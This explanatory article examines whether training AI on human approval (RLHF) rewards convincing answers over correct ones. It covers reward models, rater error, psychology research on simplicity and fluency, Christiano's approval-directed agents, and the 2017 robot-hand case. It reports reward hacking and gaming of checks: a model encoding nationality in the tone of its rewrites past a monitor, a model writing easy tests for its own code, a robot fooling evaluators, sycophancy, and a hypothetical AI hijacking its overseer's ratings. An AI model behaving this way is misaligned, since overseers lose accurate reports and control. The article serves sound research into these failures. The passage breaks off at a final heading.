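# Human approval as a proxy for truth: whether convincing answers are rewarded over correct ones

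## How human ratings train a model, and how approval can differ from correctness

Developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT train them partly on human judgement. People compare outputs and say which they prefer, and a training algorithm makes the preferred kind of output more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It relies on approval, meaning a person's favourable judgement of an output, such as a high score, a thumbs-up or a choice of one answer over another. Correctness is whether the output is right, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. People mostly approve of what looks right to them, so researchers have worried since 2014 that training on approval rewards simple, plausible or agreeable answers at the expense of correct ones.

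Suppose someone needs to borrow $10,000 and asks a chatbot which will cost less in interest, one bank's loan at 6% over five years or another's at 8% over three. The correct answer depends on whether the first bank allows early repayment, so the tidy answer that the 6% loan costs less because its rate is lower is wrong as it stands. If the borrower keeps to either schedule with ordinary monthly payments, the 6% loan costs about $1,600 in interest and the 8% loan about $1,280, because the 6% loan takes two years longer to repay. If the borrower can repay the 6% loan early without a charge and does so in three years, the interest drops to about $950, making it the cheaper loan.

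Checking the long answer takes a loan calculator and some patience, while the tidy answer takes five seconds to read and agrees with a common rule of thumb. A hurried rater with a few hundred more comparisons to do may well pick the tidy one, even if they are neither stupid nor lazy.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already answer questions, after training on a large body of text and on sample answers. The standard way of collecting human judgements comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. Text takes longer to judge, so in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four responses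 at a time, which spread the effort of reading each prompt over more responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method to train InstructGPT, and OpenAI later trained ChatGPT in largely the same way. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, with a ranking of nine answers giving 36 pairs to compare.

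The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Its input is a prompt with an answer and its output is a single number. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the numbers to the choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

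The chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by one point, it is 73%, and if A leads by two points, it is 88%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Training adjusts the reward model to give the raters' actual choices the highest possible probability, so an answer that people usually chose ends up with a higher score than the answers they passed over.

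The formula doesn't take correctness into account. If seven raters in ten pick the tidy answer about the loans, the best-fitting scores put that answer about 0.85 points ahead, whether or not it is true. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) counts this among the method's fundamental problems, because the reward model's training data consists of human approval and a model can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a remark reproduced by Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that the "chosen" answer is often not correct, since raters only preferred it to the alternatives on the screen, and all of the answers may have been wrong.

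Raters also disagree with each other. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. Scattered disagreement is fairly harmless because it averages out over many comparisons, and the 2017 work allowed for it by assuming a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random. But an error that most raters share does not average out, and more data of the same kind only reinforces it in the reward model.

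In the last step the developers train the policy. This is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards high scores. Left alone, this process can wander off into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The quantity to maximise is

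average predicted reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy hasn't changed. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the old policy. At the exact optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). If the two loan answers began equally likely and the tidy one leads by 0.85 points, the policy gives the tidy answer 70% of the time at β = 1, the same split as among the raters, and nearly 99% of the time at β = 0.2. Training can thus turn a majority preference among raters into an answer the policy gives almost every time. Experiments from 2019 to 2022 showed how small rating errors grow under this kind of optimization.

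A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Lambert notes that related techniques are often used in the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products. The reward model has no influence when N = 1, but when N = 100 the user receives whichever of the hundred answers it scores as closest to what raters approved of in the past. If those raters favoured tidy answers, the selection will too.

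### When approval and correctness come apart

This matters mainly when raters accept wrong answers or reject right ones. An answer is either right or wrong, and the rater either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Identifying which one occurred requires a gold label, which is a verdict on correctness from a more trustworthy source than the rater, such as an answer key or a hidden test. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right.

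Take two invented models. Model A is right 60% of the time, and raters accept 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Model B is right only 55% of the time. Raters accept 90% of its right answers too, but they also accept 70% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers each:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 540 | 495 |
| Right and rejected | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong and accepted | 160 | 315 |
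| Wrong and rejected | 240 | 135 |
| Approval | 70% | 81% |
| Correctness | 60% | 55% |

Ranking the models by approval puts B first by a comfortable margin, even though A is more accurate. Of the answers that raters accept, 23% of A's and 39% of B's are wrong. B also wins in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose a rater prefers an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one and otherwise chooses at random. B then wins 55.5% of the comparisons, whereas a judge who applied the same rule to correctness, using the answer key, would choose A 52.5% of the time.

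This reversal requires B's wrong answers to be more convincing than A's. Careless rating alone does not produce it. If raters accepted 40% of the wrong answers from both models, B's approval would be 67.5%, still below A's. The difference needn't be large, since the two models would have equal approval if raters accepted 40% of A's wrong answers and about 46% of B's.

The same arithmetic shows what training on approval pays for. Write a for the share of answers that are right, t for the share of right answers that raters accept, and f for the false positive rate. Then

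approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Raising accuracy by one percentage point raises approval by t − f points, and raising the false positive rate by one point raises it by 1 − a points. For model A those gains are 0.5 and 0.4, so improving accuracy raises approval slightly more. For model B they are 0.2 and 0.45, so making wrong answers more convincing raises approval more than twice as much as making fewer of them. As raters accept wrong answers more often, the gain from accuracy shrinks, and it falls to zero if f reaches t.

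When raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, training on their approval can reward convincing wrong answers. Training may not lead a model to such answers, though, since they could be harder to produce than right ones, and approval clearly carries some information about truth. Ouyang and colleagues tested their InstructGPT models on tasks where everything in the answer should come from a supplied text. The models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model they had started from, so training on ratings went along with better accuracy on those tasks.

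### Checkable, plausible and pleasant answers

A rater might pass over the correct answer about the loans for at least three different reasons, and people who write about this problem tend to treat them as one.

The rater may want an answer they can check. An answer is checkable if the rater has the time, knowledge and evidence to establish whether it is correct, so the same answer may be checkable for one rater and not for another. Preferring checkable answers is often sensible. Someone who has to act on advice from a source of unknown reliability does well to favour advice they can verify, even if an unverifiable answer might have been better. The drawback is that a correct answer that takes an hour to confirm will lose to one that takes a minute. But this preference doesn't by itself lead anyone to accept something false. In the loan case it might even favour the longer answer, if that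 answer sets out the monthly payments so that the rater can add them up.

The rater may also mistake a plausible answer, one that looks right whether or not it is, for one they have checked. Here the rater wants the truth and believes they have it, because reading the reasoning about interest rates felt like checking it, although nobody did the calculations. Casper and colleagues list limited time, inattention, and payment per example, which gives evaluators a reason to cut corners, as ordinary causes of such errors. They also describe cases where evaluators were not shown the evidence they needed to judge soundly. Errors of this kind directly raise the false positive rate.

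Finally, a person may know, or half know, that an answer is doubtful and like it anyway. If the borrower already wants the five-year loan for its low monthly payments, a reply that praises the decision is nicer to read than one that points out the $320 of extra interest. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give such replies, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Many users believe the flattery, however, and are then again mistaking a plausible answer for a correct one.

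More time, a calculator or a second opinion should help a rater who mistook a plausible answer for a checked one, but not a rater who knowingly prefers the pleasant answer. Researchers could tell these cases apart by showing raters the gold label and asking them to choose again. Ordinary preference data can't distinguish them because it records only which answer the rater preferred, and the reward model learns from that record alone.

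### Raters, users and automatic tests

Approval also depends on who the raters are and what they are told to prioritize. Raters are people a developer pays or recruits to judge outputs for training or evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues screened theirs, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. But their raters mostly judged answers to other people's questions, and the researchers acknowledged that a rater who has only the prompt to go on may misread what its writer wanted. A rater can't know, for example, whether the borrower's bank charges for early repayment. The researchers also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

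User feedback comes from people rating answers to their own questions. OpenAI confirmed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers in training. Users know their own circumstances and have a stake in the outcome, and some eventually find out whether the advice worked. But they often ask because they don't know the answer, and they usually vote long before they see any consequences. They also have feelings about the subject that a contractor lacks. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the replies, given the risk of sycophancy.

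An automatic test scores each answer without a human rater. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and sets the reward based on the result. In the loan example, a few lines of code could check the figure of $1,280, but no such program could determine whether this borrower should take on the higher monthly payment. Many requests need this kind of judgment. In Ouyang and colleagues' sample, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of requests, while classification and question answering, where an answer key is easiest to imagine, made up about 18%. Tests can have gaps too, but where a test exists, it is the most direct remedy for raters' errors.

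Current models learn from a mixture of these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rewarding ChatGPT for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and that users like. The company said that the relative weights of these rewards shape the result, but did not disclose them. Lambert describes an openly documented example, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Its developers first trained it at length on problems with checkable solutions, and later combined such problems with reward models for general preferences.

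For requests without an answer key, developers have also begun to use rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that another language model applies to each answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics as a third source of reward, alongside human feedback and automatic checks. Rubrics make the standard easier to inspect, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes rubric rewards as proxies. It reports that judges using a rubric preferred a trained model's answers, while judges without one preferred the answers the model gave before training.

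## Before chatbots: experiments on why people favour simple and fluent explanations

The tidy answer in the loan example gives a single reason, the lower interest rate, and repeats a rule of thumb most borrowers have heard. Psychologists had studied the appeal of simple explanations and familiar claims for decades before anyone trained a chatbot on ratings. Most of their participants were students judging invented diseases or obscure trivia, which differs from a contractor comparing two chatbot answers. But the experimenters knew which answers were true or more probable, information that ordinary rating data doesn't include.

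### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien called Treda, who has sore minttels and purple spots. One invented disease always causes both symptoms. Two others each cause one of them, so Treda may have the first disease or both of the others. The students picked the explanation they found most satisfying. When they were not told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. This explanation is simpler in the sense that it has fewer causes, which *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* calls node simplicity, rather than in its wording.

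That choice may be sensible, because if all three diseases are equally rare, catching one is much more likely than catching two. So Lombrozo told the next 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Each student saw only one version of the numbers. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the other two. If the diseases strike independently, about 100 aliens have both of the others, which makes the two-disease explanation twice as likely as the simple one. In a further experiment, 108 students watched slides of individual aliens testing positive or negative instead of reading the totals.

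| Likelihood of two diseases compared with one | Chose one disease (totals on paper) | Chose one disease (slides) |
|---|---|---|
| One fifteenth | 94% | 96% |
| 1.1 times | 89% | 59% |
| 1.5 times | 61% | not tested |
| Twice | 67% | 56% |
| 10 times | 39% | 41% |

Participants did respond to the frequencies, but the two-disease explanation had to be much more likely before most of them chose it. Lombrozo estimated from the paper version of the experiment that the simple explanation started with an advantage of about four to one (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). In the curve she fitted to the choices, the share choosing the single disease falls below 50% when the two-disease explanation is roughly five times as likely. The exact point is uncertain because only 18 students saw each version on paper. In the most lopsided version, where the two-disease explanation was ten times as likely,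 seven of the 18 still chose the single disease.

Weak arithmetic doesn't explain much of this. On the next page, 69% of the students correctly solved a problem that required the same kind of calculation, but they were hardly more likely than the others to choose the two diseases. About half of all participants gave probability as the reason for their choice, including some who had picked the less probable diagnosis. In the slide experiment, when the single disease was half as likely as the alternative, just under 7% of aliens had it. Participants who chose the single disease estimated 19%, and those who chose two diseases estimated 8%. Lombrozo thinks the choice came first and distorted the estimate, because the overestimate appeared only when the simple explanation was improbable.

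In her last experiment, Lombrozo did the multiplication for the participants. The two-disease explanation was 1.5 times as likely as the single disease, and she added a sentence stating, among other things, that about 73 aliens had both diseases. Only 17% then chose the single disease, compared with 61% without the sentence. Asking other students for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made less difference. 46% still chose the single disease, and the drop from 61% was not statistically significant. So most of these students seem to have assumed without checking that the simple explanation was more likely, rather than knowingly choosing it over a likelier one. Lombrozo also describes an earlier experiment by David Lagnado, who gave 20 computer science graduate students the combined probabilities and showed each several versions. None of them preferred the simple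 explanation when it was less likely.

A newer study, reported by Neuroscience News, found the same preference in a similar diagnosis task. Participants typically blamed a single disease even when a combination might have been more accurate.

### Repetition, legibility and irrelevant neuroscience

Processing fluency is the ease with which someone takes in information, and repetition is the best-studied way of increasing it. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had students rate their confidence in 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The statements were plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. They included the true statement that lithium is the lightest metal and the false one that the capybara is the largest marsupial (it's a rodent). Students became more confident in the statements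 that were repeated in every session, whether true or false, while their ratings of the others didn't change. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that people rated statements as truer the more often they had seen them.

This effect has held up well. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unreported, and after correcting for this they estimated a small effect of 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time. Most of the studies had some risk of bias, largely because the researchers had not registered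 their plans in advance, but the more rigorous studies did not find significantly different effects.

Repetition has much less effect on how true a statement seems if people judge its truth when they first encounter it. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 when participants had only read or heard the statements the first time, and of 0.10, which is not clearly different from zero, when they had judged whether each one was true. Hasher's students had also judged the statements the first time, but their sessions were two weeks apart, and the protection seems to wear off after about two days. Extra time at the later judgement made no detectable difference, nor did a general warning that some statements were false. Learning that a particular statement was false did help, at least when people learned it through feedback, and they then rated the repeated falsehood as less true than a new statement.

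This probably means that telling raters to focus on accuracy helps less than one would hope with common misconceptions. A rater may have heard the rule of thumb about interest rates many times before without ever considering whether it was true.

The evidence on legibility is weaker. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown on a white background in colours that were easy to read, such as strong blue or red, or harder to read, such as yellow. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often, but the difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments based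 on a later study of colour contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, but the contrast had no effect on their judgements of truth. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the colour effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. *Judging fast and slow* (2021) cites experiments in which concrete wording and rhyme also raised ratings of truth, but likewise describes repetition as the strongest and most reliable source of such effects.

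People can also find an explanation more satisfying when it includes irrelevant information. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that mostly restated the finding. Half of the explanations also included irrelevant references to brain scans or brain regions. For example, one of the findings described was that people overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, and the neuroscience version added that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe. Ordinary adults and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience, but neuroscience experts did not. The effect was strongest for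 bad explanations, though all three groups still preferred good ones. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) replicated the effect in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, and found that adding brain images made no further difference.

### When people prefer the more complicated explanation

The added neuroscience made those explanations longer and more complicated, which fits badly with the idea that people prefer simple answers. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) reviewed this research in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence—Driven Symptom Checker* before testing explanations from a medical chatbot. They report that laboratory experiments had mostly found a preference for simplicity, but that in more natural settings complexity made explanations more satisfying. They also warn that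 experiments using invented alien diseases are designed to remove any prior knowledge, and that the participants were often psychology students or people screened for literacy.

In *Evaluating everyday explanations*, Zemla and colleagues (2017) had people rate real explanations from online sources, including Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, where people ask for easy accounts of difficult subjects. Simplicity did not predict the ratings, and people preferred explanations that named more causal mechanisms. The researchers suggested that readers want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

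People also seem to want more complex explanations for more complex events, according to several studies cited by Woodcock and colleagues. A nail is enough to explain a flat tyre, but someone who asks why a bank collapsed may distrust an answer that gives only one cause.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, offer a way to reconcile these results. A simple explanation is usually more likely before anyone looks at the evidence, but a complex one often fits the evidence better. They argue that people use simplicity as a rough guide to prior likelihood and complexity as a rough guide to fit, so their preference depends on which consideration is more prominent. In their experiments, people favoured simple explanations more strongly when causes always produced their effects than when they did so only sometimes, and more strongly for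 physical systems than for social ones. Lombrozo's diseases always produced their symptoms, so her set-up favoured simple explanations.

People's preference for simplicity also depends on how the causes and effects are connected. Liquin and Lombrozo varied these connections and gave 544 adults a simple and a complex explanation. The preference was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, as in Treda's case. It was modest when there was one effect and the two causes could produce it only together. When either of the two causes could produce the effect alone, people preferred the explanation with both.

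People are most likely to prefer a simple explanation when one cause covers everything they want explained, the causes work reliably, and they know little about the subject and haven't seen the probabilities worked out. The loan question meets most of these conditions, since it looks like a matter of comparing two rates. But someone asking why their sleep has got worse may well prefer six causes to one. Approval is still a worry, because an answer can list six causes and be wrong about all of them. Because the preference for simplicity varies, it is harder to predict which wrong answers people will like, and less surprising that researchers later found chatbot raters preferring longer answers.

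### Why the shortcuts work, and how selection breaks them

These habits are reasonable for someone who can't check everything. In the first row of the table, each disease affects one alien in fifteen, so a single disease is fifteen times as likely as a particular pair, and the students who chose the single disease were right. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) discuss the possibility that people use simplicity as a substitute for probabilities they don't know. Hassan and Barber point out that fluency and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. One likely reason for the link is that people who check a fact independently tend to arrive at the same truth, while their mistakes differ, so the truth gets repeated more often.

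Judging answers by their simplicity or fluency becomes less reliable once someone chooses answers for those qualities. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, suggested doing roughly that with good intentions. They cited Lombrozo's results and wrote that AI systems might give simpler explanations, which people are more likely to understand and accept, if the main goal is to establish trust.

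Invented numbers show what can go wrong. Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time, and that each answer reads roughly, smoothly or very smoothly:

| | Rough | Smooth | Very smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 25% | 15% |

A reader who trusts only answers that read smoothly or very smoothly will be right 72% of the time, compared with 60% for a reader who trusts every answer. If a best-of-N system scores a model's answers only on how smoothly they read, the answer it keeps from three draws is right 65% of the time, so a little selection helps. With ten draws the figure falls to 51%, and with a hundred it falls to 33%, because the system almost always finds a very smooth answer, and two thirds of those are wrong.

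The fall depends on the assumption that very smooth answers are more often wrong. There is some reason to expect this, since a correct answer about the loans has to mention early repayment, which a wrong one can leave out. But if the smoothest answers were also the most accurate, drawing more of them would keep helping. Training can also weaken the cue by teaching the policy to write every answer very smoothly. Readers then can't use smoothness to tell correct answers from wrong ones, and a reader who still relies on it will accept every wrong answer the model gives.

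People can learn to stop treating fluency as a sign of truth. *Reversing the Truth Effect* first replicated the finding that people rate fluent statements as truer. In a second experiment, a learning phase changed the usual link between fluency and truth, and the effect reversed. In a third, participants learned from differences in colour contrast that easy-to-read statements tended to be false, and they then rated repeated statements as less true. They could learn this because the experimenter told them which statements were true. A rater who is never told which answers are correct has no comparable way to learn that fluent answers have become less reliable.

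## 2014 to 2018: the concern is stated, and a robot hand gives the first example

Participants in those experiments judged explanations written by a researcher, but a machine trained on approval writes its own and can search for the ones people will rate highest. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described this danger in December 2014, in an essay arguing that human approval should guide machines.

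### Approval instead of goals

Most writing on AI safety at the time assumed that advanced machines would pursue goals, and focused on how to give them the right ones. Christiano worried that a machine with a slightly wrong goal might never correct the mistake and would have a reason to hide it. He instead proposed an approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, he stated the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider *a* to be a good action "upon reflection".

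The reflection matters a great deal. In one version, the machine estimates how the overseer would rate the action, from 0 to 1, if they understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The contractors in the 2017 robot experiments spent only a few seconds on each comparison. In another version, which is closer to what developers later built, the machine learns to predict ratings from the overseer's examples. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

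He thought such machines would fail gently. If an overseer rated actions carelessly, the machine would do careless work, and someone would notice and fix it. People could also start with simple machines and improve the machine and the overseer together.

Christiano also described the proposal's main limit, which is that the machine takes an action only if it looks good to both machine and overseer, so it can do no better than the less able of the two. In chess, a machine should make moves that are actually good, but an approval-directed machine would pass over a winning queen sacrifice if it predicted that the overseer, even after hours of study, would see only a lost queen.

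That limit prevents the machine from taking some good actions without reliably preventing bad ones. An action "looks good" to the machine when the machine predicts a high rating, and the machine's own assessment of the action matters only if it affects that prediction. Christiano acknowledged in the same essay that an overseer might give high ratings to actions they don't understand, and that a machine maximizing approval might find those actions and take them.

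Even an overseer who never makes a mistake can mislead a machine if the ratings don't reflect how much is at stake. Christiano imagined a machine deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it estimates has a 1% chance of collapsing. The machine predicts that its overseer will know whether the bridge would collapse. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the machine drives across. If the overseer would instead rate a safe detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would collapse, the machine takes the detour. Comparisons between two answers have a similar weakness, because they record which answer the rater preferred but not how bad the other one was.

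### Searching for the highest rating

Christiano's *In defense of maximization* sets out the objection in full. He imagines a machine that mostly acts without supervision, while an overseer reviews a small fraction of its proposed actions before it takes them. The machine always chooses the action that would get the highest rating if reviewed. But approval is only a proxy for good consequences, and the two are especially likely to differ at the extremes. The highest-rated action may be one that the overseer misunderstands and so believes will have impossibly good results. The most persuasive argument may be the one that best exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, just looking at a proposed action could compromise the overseer's computer and hand over control of the ratings. These failures might be rare among ordinary actions, but maximizing approval amounts to searching for them.

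Christiano didn't think this was fatal, and he gave four replies. One is that the overseer approves of actions rather than consequences. A machine that is rewarded for good-looking results can pursue them in any way, including through a long plan to tamper with the evidence. If the overseer rates each action separately, the machine has much less to exploit.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this idea and cites Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar aim. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from a whole sequence of steps, so an early step can be reinforced for setting up a later step that earns reward. MONA trains each step only on its own reward. That reward can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, but not what actually happened later.

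In one experiment, a language model processed invented loan applications in two steps. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. For one teacher who earned $355 a year more than she spent, the summary described her finances favourably when she was Welsh, but described the same figures as a cause for concern when she was English. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch this. Under the new method, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

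In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it wrote very easy tests and code that passed them but did badly on the researchers' hidden tests. With the new method, its code scored lower on the model's own tests and higher on the hidden ones.

These were small, artificial settings, and the overseer's approval may not have contributed much to the results. In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results barely changed. The model probably stopped passing on the nationality because it no longer received any reward for helping the next step.

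The method can't prevent a bad action that earns a high rating on its own. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example and show that the model still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of its current action. A chatbot's answer about two loans is one action, so approving of actions rather than consequences does little about a convincing wrong answer, though it helps against elaborate schemes.

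It may even rule out a useful remedy. Farquhar and colleagues found that the cheating came back when they based approval on the simulated outcome of each step. They mention a proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated outcomes of an AI's advice. Seeing those outcomes could help a borrower judge an answer about loans. So information about outcomes may make single answers easier to judge but also bring back the reward for longer schemes.

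Christiano also replied that the overseer can get help from other AI systems of similar ability. These systems could point out misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, or two of them could argue for different actions in front of the overseer. Researchers developed this last idea, called debate, from 2018. In the loan example, a second system could mention early repayment, and the borrower could check that in the contract.

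This works only if the objections are more convincing when they are right. In the invented example earlier, raters accepted 90% of model B's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so each extra point of accuracy raised approval by 0.2 points. Suppose a helper persuades raters to reject half the wrong answers they would have accepted and a tenth of the right ones. Raters then accept 81% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, and each point of accuracy raises approval by 0.46 points. But if the helper persuades them to reject half of both, they accept 45% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, and each point of accuracy raises approval by only 0.1 points. Raters accept fewer wrong answers in that case, but training rewards accuracy half as much as it did without the helper.

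Another reply is to have slightly weaker AI systems look for faults in the rating process before the overseer uses it. This is the most sensible precaution against the compromised computer, since it would be too late to fix anything after such an attack. But the weaker systems won't find faults that only the stronger system can discover, and those become more likely as the gap between the two grows.

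Finally, Christiano suggested making the machine's internal reasoning approval-directed as well. The overseer would disapprove of any step that searched for ways to mislead them, so the machine wouldn't take it, even if it led to a higher rating. This would remove the search, but the overseer would have to judge internal steps that may be harder to understand than the final action. Critics objected that this only moves the overseer's errors from judging actions to judging internal steps. Standard RLHF has no such safeguard and raises the probability of a high-scoring answer regardless of how the model arrived at it. Christiano considered this the biggest open question about his proposal. He couldn't think of a credible scenario in which maximizing approval was especially dangerous, but he said he would be more comfortable with systems that didn't apply their ingenuity to exploiting their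 users.

### The robot hand

A concrete example appeared in June 2017, when OpenAI announced the research behind *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. The announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot began by moving at random. As in the team's other experiments, people compared pairs of short clips, and a reward model that predicted their choices guided the training.

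The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object when it wasn't holding anything. A single camera gives little information about depth, so a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it. OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make distances easier to judge, and reported that this fixed the problem. They gave no figures for how many evaluators had made the mistake or how often the robot actually grasped the object afterwards.

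The original evaluators didn't have the white lines, which were added to the published clip to help people see that the hand isn't holding the ball. They also didn't know the trick in advance, as anyone watching the clip now does. Some people who have seen the clip find the example weak because the failure is plain to them.

The robot didn't need to know that a person was watching. If some early movements happened to line the hand up with the object, and evaluators preferred those clips, the reward model would score similar positions higher and training would make them more common. Hovering in the right place is probably also easier to learn than grasping the object. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects cases where a system satisfied the letter of its task but not the purpose. It describes this agent as having "learned to fool the human evaluator". That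 is a fair description of the result, but the case isn't evidence that the robot intended to deceive anyone.

Krakovna and colleagues trace the robot hand's error to the human feedback, which makes it different from the other failures the 2017 team reported. When the team trained its reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept the ball going back and forth endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what people wanted, and collecting new comparisons throughout training helped. New comparisons would probably not have helped with the hand, because people watching through the same camera would have kept approving of it.

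The team knew that evaluators can only reward what they can see. It removed the penalty for excessive joint force from the standard scoring for its simulated robots because a person watching a clip can't see force. It also told contractors to judge only events they "actually witness". This instruction is sensible because it stops people from guessing, but it ties approval to what the camera shows. *When Your AIs Deceive You* later used the robot hand example to introduce a mathematical treatment of evaluators who see only part of what happens.

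When the clips did show what mattered, human judgement worked well. People taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a scoring formula that produced a less elegant backflip. On a walking task, human feedback produced better results than automatic feedback based on the task's official score, apparently because the contractors had been asked to favour a robot that stood upright.

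The robot hand example shows that training on approval can produce behaviour that looks right but isn't, even when the evaluators want the truth and the task is as simple as picking something up. The example is little evidence of how often this happens. The problem was also visual, so the researchers could fix it by making depth visible. With a wrong answer about loans, there is no equally obvious piece of missing information to add. Finding out whether chatbots learn to write convincing wrong answers required separate experiments.

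### Steiner's general charge

In December 2022 Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, extended the objection from RLHF to two methods meant to improve on it, debate and iterated amplification. He argued that all three encourage a system to promote claims according to what people find "most convincing and palatable", rather than what is true. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes him alongside the robot hand example. Christiano developed iterated amplification after his work on approval-directed agents. In amplification, a person works on a hard question with the help of AI assistants, a new system learns to imitate the person and assistants together, and the process repeats with the new system as the assistant. Steiner objected that the information moving through this process depends on what people choose to pass on.

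"Convincing" and "palatable" match the earlier distinction between plausible and pleasant answers, so better evidence would help mainly against the convincing ones. Steiner said that optimizing for approval would matter little if people didn't make systematic mistakes. His criticism is therefore about what these methods reward. The amount of harm depends on how often people are wrong in the same direction, and on whether amplification or debate makes those shared errors less common.

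One reply to Steiner was that people would eventually notice such failures and correct them, as they do with other technologies. The robot hand supports this, since OpenAI noticed the failure and found a fix. But seeing that the ball wasn't in the hand is much easier than seeing that a long legal or medical answer is wrong. Steiner answered that his standard was higher than avoiding catastrophe. He wanted training to reward a system for doing the best thing.

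### Judging the plan before it works

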